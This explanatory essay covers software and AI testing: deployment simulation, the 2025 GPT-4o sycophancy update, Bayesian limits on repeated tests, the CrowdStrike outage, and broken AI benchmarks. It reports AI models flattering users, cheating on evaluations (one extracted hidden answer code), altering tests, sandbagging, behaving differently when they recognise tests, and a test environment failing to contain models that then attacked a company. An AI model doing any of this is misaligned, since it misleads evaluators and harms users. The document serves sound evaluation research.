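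Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. If OpenAI let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judging model then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

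This is impressive, although the judge was an AI model and might miss differences that matter to the agent. The original session is also less useful if the new model takes a very different path from the old one, and developers may most need to see those sessions. OpenAI has kept using the method for agents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

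### What old conversations cannot contain

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Looking for such failures still requires tests that concentrate on dangerous cases.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones because nobody has written grading instructions for them. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that their search would have found it before release, but this is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. This rules out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, and it assumes that the search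 detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

The sample also left out conversations from business accounts, from other companies' software and from users who do not let OpenAI use their data, as well as any with attached files. A forecast based on it applies to the kinds of conversations that remain, and is of little use for predicting how the model will behave at a company that gives it contracts all day.

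In each replay, the new model writes only one reply, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. A user might have answered the new model differently, trusted it more or asked it for something else. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this may matter little for the behaviours counted. But neither method would detect a change that develops over weeks of use.

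The hardest case is a model with a new ability, because conversations with the old model contain few requests for things it could not do. Williams and colleagues accept that their results do not show that the method works when models' abilities change suddenly. All their forecasts were for successive models in one series, which people probably used in similar ways.

Older conversations are less useful for forecasting how a model will behave. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people had with earlier OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI notes that the ways people use AI have shifted since then. Forecasts from WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, so outside researchers can learn something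 from it, but OpenAI has much better evidence.

### The GPT-4o update

Even a trial with real users can miss a serious fault. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

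OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The company tested the model on mathematics, coding, general conversation and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health. Experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others keep the old one.

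The evaluations of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the experts said that it felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' unease and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

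The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. So even in an ordinary chatbot, testing the changes separately did not predict their combined effect. Users' reactions to earlier replies also helped to shape later ones, which created a feedback loop.

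In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may be pleased to hear that the idea is brave and learn only months later that it was bad. A short trial will record the user's initial approval but end long before they come to regret the decision.

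Deployment simulation might not have caught the flattery either, unless somebody had written a grading instruction for it or the search for new misbehaviour had found it. The A/B test had real users, real messages and the real service, so it had none of the mismatches that made the forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate. But it measured whether users liked the answers, when OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for them.

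## How faults in the tests limit what a pass can show

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured user approval, which could not reveal the update's fault, so extending the trial to more users would only have produced more approval. Likewise, repeating any test that cannot detect a system's fault will only produce more passes.

Suppose a hospital tests its dose calculator on randomly chosen patients. With probability b, the test framework is broken in a way that makes it pass everything, perhaps because a script compares the program's answers with themselves. If the framework works, each run catches a faulty program with probability d. A faulty program then passes n runs in a row with probability

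P = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same, so P never falls below b however many times the hospital repeats the test.

Let f be the probability, before any testing, that the program is faulty. If a sound program always passes, then after n passes the probability of a fault is

fP / (fP + 1 − f).

With f = 10%, b = 2% and d = 50%, one pass lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 5.4%, and ten passes lower it to 0.23%. No number of passes can lower it below 0.22%, or about 1 in 450.

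This assumes that the runs of a working framework are independent, which is optimistic, because running the same test on the same patient twice adds nothing. It also assumes that the framework is no more likely to be broken when the program is faulty, but a hurried team may well make mistakes in both. On the other hand, a framework that was only partly broken would catch some faults, so further runs would keep helping, though slowly.

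Suppose the hospital also has a second framework, which different people built in a different way. It too has a 2% chance of being broken, independently of the first, so the probability that both are broken is only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. The table shows the probability that the program is faulty after it has passed every run.

| Runs passed | One framework, certain to work | One framework, 2% chance of being broken | Runs split equally between two such frameworks |
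|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 0.23% | 0.028% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 0.22% | 0.0049% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.22% | 0.0044% |

Five passes on each of the two frameworks are stronger evidence than endless passes on one. But if the second framework is broken in half of the cases where the first one is, even endless passes on both leave 0.11%, half the figure for one framework.

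The same formula applies in cryptography, where programs need large prime numbers and check them with the Rabin–Miller test. Each round has at least a three-in-four chance of rejecting a number that isn't prime, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to at most 2^−128. But Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) point out in *Too good to be true* that a memory error can change one bit of the program and make it accept every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program that stays in ordinary memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, a memory error is the more likely cause of a wrong acceptance, so the other 43 rounds barely reduce the risk, while error-correcting memory would reduce it far more.

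### Independent lines of evidence

Scientific reports sometimes put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

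Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The hospital's 0.22% comes from the same calculation. It is roughly the 2% chance of a broken framework multiplied by the original 10% chance of a fault.

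The 2% figure is invented but doesn't look especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite audits that found error rates of around 88% in spreadsheets in real use.

When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated it than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point while accepting that, in general, a flawed argument might overstate a risk as easily as understate it. For an ordinary risk of 10%, correcting for possible flaws might change the estimate only to 10.001%. The problem is therefore serious mainly for people who make extreme claims. A hospital that would accept a 1% chance of a fault would also accept 0.22%.

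One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. An influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had overlooked that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. They corrected the estimate to under one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion even though the original argument was flawed.

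Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, and they praise a later study of whether their main test case, Europe's Large Hadron Collider, could make dangerous black holes. The study first argues that any such black holes would quickly decay. If they did not, they would have to shed their electric charge quickly for the collider's black holes to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Current physics suggests that they could not lose it that quickly. If that reasoning also fails, the survival of dense stars limits how fast the black holes could grow.

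Several weaker arguments can withstand doubt better than a single strong one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal cases, compares one piece of evidence that favours guilt by ten billion to one with ten independent pieces that each favour it by ten to one. If nobody doubts the evidence, the two are equally strong. Suppose instead that each piece has a 1% chance of being fabricated, and that fabricated evidence would appear whether or not the suspect was guilty. The single strong piece then favours guilt by only about 100 to one, while the ten weaker pieces together still favour it by about four billion to one.

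Doubts about tests are seldom neatly separate. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a two-legged argument that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, which is misleading if the oracle is wrong. The other is a proof that the program meets its specification, which is misleading if the specification is wrong. They cautiously assume that a wrong oracle passes everything and that any program can be verified against a wrong specification.

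In one of their examples, an expert who had only the tests, or only the proof, would put the chance that the claim is false at 12%. With both, she puts it at 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. The example is also favourable, because the expert puts the chance that the oracle and the specification are both wrong at 10%, when independence would imply 17.5%. Using 17.5% in the same formula leaves a doubt of about 7%.

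In another example, both are wrong with probability 10%, rather than the 4% that independence would imply. Adding the proof to the tests then reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%. This example is probably closer to ordinary practice, because whoever writes the expected answers has usually read the specification. Similarly, the pharmacist who checks the hospital's calculator by hand with the same estimating equation adds little independent evidence.

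### Deciding whether a result is right

Computers can now generate millions of test inputs, but somebody still has to know what the program should do with each one. Researchers call this the *oracle problem*. For *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on this problem and related subjects. They found that researchers had made much less progress on checking outputs than on generating inputs.

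They compare real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right, which they call the *ground truth*. Nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle lets faults through, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. The pharmacist is an unsound oracle because she accepts 625 mg for the amputee.

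In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if no oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct) exists for them or if working out the right answer is too difficult. Many scientific programs fit this description because people write them to calculate answers they don't already know. Testers can still reject some wrong answers. The software-testing site DevelopSense illustrates Weyuker's point with a program that calculates cosines. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a result of 4.2 must be wrong, but a program that returned 0.5 for every angle would pass this check.

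A tester without an oracle can compare the program with its previous release or with another program that does the same job, as the Csmith team did with compilers. However, separately written programs often share mistakes.

She can also check relations between outputs, which is called *metamorphic testing*. Doubling the target exposure of carboplatin should double the dose. Suppose a programmer forgets the brackets in Calvert's formula and writes

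dose = target exposure × GFR + 25.

For a GFR of 60, this gives 325 mg for a target exposure of 5 and 625 mg for a target exposure of 10. Twice 325 is 650, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the right dose for anyone. But if the programmer keeps the brackets and mistypes 25 as 52, the program gives 560 mg and 1,120 mg. The second dose is double the first, so the program passes even though both doses are far too high.

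The tester might also require that losing a leg not change the dose, because it does not change how well the kidneys work. The hospital's calculator would fail this test, because losing a leg lowers creatinine and the calculator responds by raising the dose. She would not need to measure anyone's kidney function, but she would still need to think of amputees, which is the hard part.

Testers can find out what a set of tests misses by planting faults on purpose. De Millo and Lipton, two of the critics of program proofs, helped to introduce this method, called *mutation testing*, in 1978. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as turning 25 into 52, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they can't detect that change. The hospital would learn in this way that its doubling test was not enough, and could add a patient whose dose somebody had worked out by hand. The proportion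 of planted faults that the tests catch is also an estimate of d, but only a rough one, because some changes don't affect what the program does and missing them is not a failure of the tests.

Catching a single fault proves that the framework does not pass everything, but it does not justify removing the 2% from the hospital's calculation, because a framework can catch most faults and still miss the kind that the program has. It is more useful to treat b as the probability that the framework misses that kind of fault. Planted faults reduce b only to the extent that they resemble the real one. For example, a tool that plants faults by altering lines of code cannot reproduce the mistake of forgetting a group of patients.

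### Flaky tests and bugs in test code

Many tests are *flaky*, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, so even a sound program can fail them. A test may stop waiting for a reply too soon, or run out of time because the machine is busy. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of repaired tests for the SAP HANA database, concludes that a single flaky test can have several causes.

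Flaky tests can be a small minority. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) examined 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a program for working with quantum computers. The researchers ran each release's tests 10,000 times. Of 27,026 different tests, 62 (about 0.23%) both passed and failed on the same release. Each release had 15 flaky tests on average. If each of these failed in 1% of runs, a sound release would fail at least one of them 14% of the time.

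Flaky tests also take up developers' time. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs them automatically. Of the 19 developers who estimated how much time the tool had saved them, eight said a day or more per test.

Developers who are used to false alarms often rerun a failed test and accept the program if it passes. This makes real faults easier to miss. Suppose a fault makes a test fail half the time. A single run has a 50% chance of catching it. If the developer allows up to three attempts and accepts the first pass, the chance falls to 12.5%, because all three attempts must fail.

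False alarms also make a perfect record suspicious. Suppose the hospital's framework, when it works, wrongly fails a sound program in 5% of runs. It would then pass a sound program a hundred times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. A broken framework would always give a hundred passes, and the hospital initially estimated a 2% chance that its framework was broken. After a hundred passes, a broken framework is therefore the more likely explanation, and the probability that the program is faulty is back up to about 8%, close to its starting value.

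Gunn and colleagues find the same effect in police identity parades. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, if three witnesses all choose the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to about 94%. With ten, it is only about 59%, because ten witnesses would rarely all agree unless the parade was biased. They note that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

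Littlewood and Wright searched for sets of beliefs that would produce a similar result, and found some. In an extreme case, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced an expert's confidence in a system from 99.6% to 67%. The lack of failures made her suspect the oracle, which led her to doubt the specification and then the program. They also found a case in which a successful proof would raise confidence on its own but lowered it when added to successful testing. They leave open whether real experts ever hold such beliefs, and the numbers are odd enough to make that doubtful. Still, a tester who has never seen a failure should at least check whether her framework can produce one.

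Tests are programs too, and sometimes large ones. Derby, an Apache Software Foundation database, had 370,000 lines of test code for 386,000 lines of ordinary code. In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah searched the records of 448 Apache projects and found 5,556 reports of test bugs that developers had fixed, from 211 (47%) of the projects.

The researchers studied 443 of the reports in detail. In 97% of them, the test could fail even though the program was correct, and about a fifth of these false alarms came from flaky tests. In the other 15, the test passed even though the program might have been faulty. Six of the 15 lacked a needed check, four checked the wrong thing, and five never ran the code they were meant to test. One of these tests searched in a session where the test data was not visible, so it always got an empty result.

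When developers repaired these 15 tests, two of them failed immediately because the program itself was faulty. In one case, the test had never checked whether the jobs it started had succeeded.

The 3% is weak evidence of how common such silent bugs are. People report false alarms because they interrupt work, but nobody has a reason to investigate a test that wrongly passes. This difference in reporting probably affects most records of faulty tests, including those for AI benchmarks.

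### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system and starts before most other software. CrowdStrike regularly sends it data files, which add new patterns to look for but do not change the program itself.

On July 19, 2024, one of these files made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare around the world, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*.

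CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a way to detect attacks that use *named pipes*, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. A definitions file stated that each pattern could examine 21 values about a pipe, but the program supplied only 20. A pattern can require a specific value or use a *wildcard*, which matches anything. As long as patterns used a wildcard for the 21st value, the program never tried to read it.

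The new feature then passed a whole series of checks:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Twelve automated test cases | Every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| A stress test on several operating systems | Its pattern matched any possible value |
| The first updates sent to customers | None of them used the 21st field |
| The validator, which examined each new file | It assumed that the program would supply 21 values |

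CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that the early updates performed as expected in production. Microsoft's certification programme also required extensive testing of each version of Falcon, but those tests used the data files that existed at the time.

On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator approved both. When Windows next reported activity on a named pipe, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever lay beyond the end of the list and treated it as the address of some text, but the address was invalid. This error would probably have closed only one program if it had happened in an ordinary application, but Falcon was running in the core of the operating system, so the whole computer stopped.

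CrowdStrike did not try the file on a small group of customers before sending it more widely, and its analysis lists the lack of a staged rollout among the failings. By the evening of July 29, about 99% of installations of the affected kind were online again.

A preliminary review had attributed the crash to the validator. According to the full analysis, the crash required three things together: the mismatch between 21 and 20, a program that did not check the length of its list before reading from it, and the lack of any test with something specific in the 21st field. This is the company's own account, but it includes data from a crashed machine showing the 20 valid entries followed by the invalid one, which makes the explanation easy to believe.

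The checks were numerous and varied, but none of them could detect this fault, so b was 1. Another thousand test cases with the same wildcard would also have passed, as would another year of updates that did not change the field. The validator resembled the pharmacist because it checked each file against the definitions that the file's writers had used, but the error was a mismatch between those definitions and the program.

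Loading the new file onto a few test computers would very likely have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike had done this only for the first pattern of each type, but now does it for all of them. Planting a fault might also have helped. If the program had originally supplied all 21 values and an engineer had removed the last one as an experiment, the twelve test cases would still have passed, and she would have known that the tests were incomplete.

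CrowdStrike has since added tests that put something specific in every field, and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. The new tests catch mistakes like the one the company has already made, while the length check prevents the crash whatever mistake put the wrong number in the file, even one no tester has thought of.

### Who tests the tests

CrowdStrike's validator, which checked other people's work, contained a logic error. Another program could have checked the validator, but that program might also have been wrong. Ord and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further argument. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as useful tools that sometimes lead testers to the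 wrong decision.

This regress has no end, but the doubts usually get smaller. Suppose an outside engineer audits the hospital's framework. If her audit works, it catches nine broken frameworks out of ten, but there is a 5% chance that it is worthless and approves everything. If she approves the framework, the probability that it is broken falls from 2% to about 0.3%, and the chance of a fault after endless passes falls from 0.22% to 0.033%. If the audit were certain to work, that chance would fall to 0.023%. Doubt about the audit therefore changes the chance of a fault by about 0.01 percentage points, and doubt about whoever checked the auditor would normally change it by less.

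Ord and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and a report's estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million, the average is about one in ten million. Their method raises the report's estimate by a factor of a thousand, and serious doubt about the method lowers the result by a factor of ten.

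The doubts shrink like this only if each check can fail independently of the one below it. If the auditor also assumes that nobody will use the 21st field, or that every patient has two legs, her approval adds no assurance on that point, and neither does the approval of any later reviewer who shares the assumption. Hiring someone with different knowledge, such as a kidney specialist, may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another layer of review.

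All the probabilities in such a calculation are judgements too. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from "the inevitability of uncertainty" and look for ways to make cautious claims. Testers can decide when to stop without an exact value of b, as long as they are reasonably sure that the remaining doubt is small compared with the risk they will accept. A hospital that would tolerate a 1% chance of a faulty calculator could stop after ten passes even if b were 5%, since the chance of a fault would be about 0.6%. If it would tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance, b would have to be below about one in 100,000, and the hospital could not establish that by running more tests with the same framework.

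## Errors, cheating and test recognition in AI evaluations

Developers compare AI models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark can have any of the faults of other test frameworks. A capable model can make those faults matter more by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, or by detecting that it is being tested and behaving differently.

### Benchmarks with broken tasks

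SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. It contains past bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the programmers' fixes and the tests that came with them. The model gets the bug report and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds if its repair passes all of them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 that seemed fair. Developers then used this set, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure of programming ability.

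In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an older model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

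In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model that called its function anything else would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the problem described only one of them.

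The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the set. If nobody can solve them honestly, the highest possible honest score is 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, so those problems had evidently been in their training data. A rising score could therefore mean that models were becoming better at programming or that they had memorized more of the answers.

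OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly tests that reject correct code. Tests that accept faulty code attract less attention, as with the silent bugs in Apache's test code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that models could pass 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair, and that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong as a result.

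OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Overall, the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

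The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed roughly a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed what the tests required or looked it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

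These problems also occur outside programming tests. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used benchmarks for AI agents and examined ten of them closely. They checked whether each task required the ability it was meant to test, and whether a pass meant that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed the first check and seven failed the second. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

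In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative. The benchmark deliberately includes some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts the agent as successful if it leaves the booking alone. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when it came out, scored 35%.

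The table gives this and other faults that Zhu and colleagues measured. The effects are in percentage points unless it states otherwise.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Programming | The agent can replace the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
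| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or layout | About 31 too high |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking websites | Scoring looks for a command in a log, whether or not it ran | 32.5 too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Using a computer | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 too low for one agent |

Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, and the benchmarks' makers may have repaired some of them since 2025, so seven in ten cannot be taken as the failure rate for benchmarks in general. The errors are large, and some raise scores while others lower them, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct them. Some are also easy to find. For example, running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.

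### A model that cheated too much to measure

Zhu's team had to work out itself how an agent might replace SWE-Lancer's tests. By 2026, models were finding such loopholes on their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where the length is how long a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on each task, runs the model on it about eight times, and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

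P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 10 hours and b = 1 would succeed on about 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In its standard agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

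| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 70% if METR counts it as success, and 50% if METR discards those attempts. These rates would suggest time horizons below, above and at 16 hours respectively, although the model did the same thing in each case.

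METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them could also bias the estimate upwards if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts would be the ones that were going well.

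The confidence intervals cover only random variation under a given rule, so more runs would have narrowed them without helping METR choose a rule. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a slightly different test might have produced different figures for the same model.

Even without cheating, 11.3 hours would have been a rough estimate. METR had acknowledged in January 2026 that its tasks included relatively few that the latest models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them.

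The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by type of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

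METR still had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This claim is easier to support than an estimate in hours because it is much vaguer, but it depends partly on OpenAI's scores, which cheating may also have inflated. METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information.

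METR's later evaluations relied on a similar mixture. In September, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all provided by Anthropic, together with past trends and a few tests of its own. Later that month, METR ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 and did not try to judge whether the model had any particular alignment properties. In November, METR described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

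METR still uses time horizons. It published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One new task required models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models can help find faults in existing tests, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro, but people apparently still have to invent new ones.

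A test environment also has to contain the model. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that in July 2026 one of OpenAI's test environments failed to contain the models being tested, and they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness can make AI test results misleading, much as speeds recorded from a marked police car are a poor guide to how people usually drive. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or may deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

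The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested, which researchers call *verbalised* awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol made such remarks far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

That could be good news or bad news. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, and mentions the fact in a share v of those, testers will see remarks at a rate of

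r = a × v.

A model that mentions being tested in 5% of tests could be recognising 5% of them and always saying so, or recognising half and saying so one time in ten. A fall in this rate may mean that a new model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often. OpenAI raises the second possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment and showing "substantial situational awareness".

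To detect awareness that a model does not put into words, researchers have to examine its internal workings. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools, which translate some of a model's internal activity into terms people can understand, review transcripts from its automated audits. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the latest figures from Anthropic:

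| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
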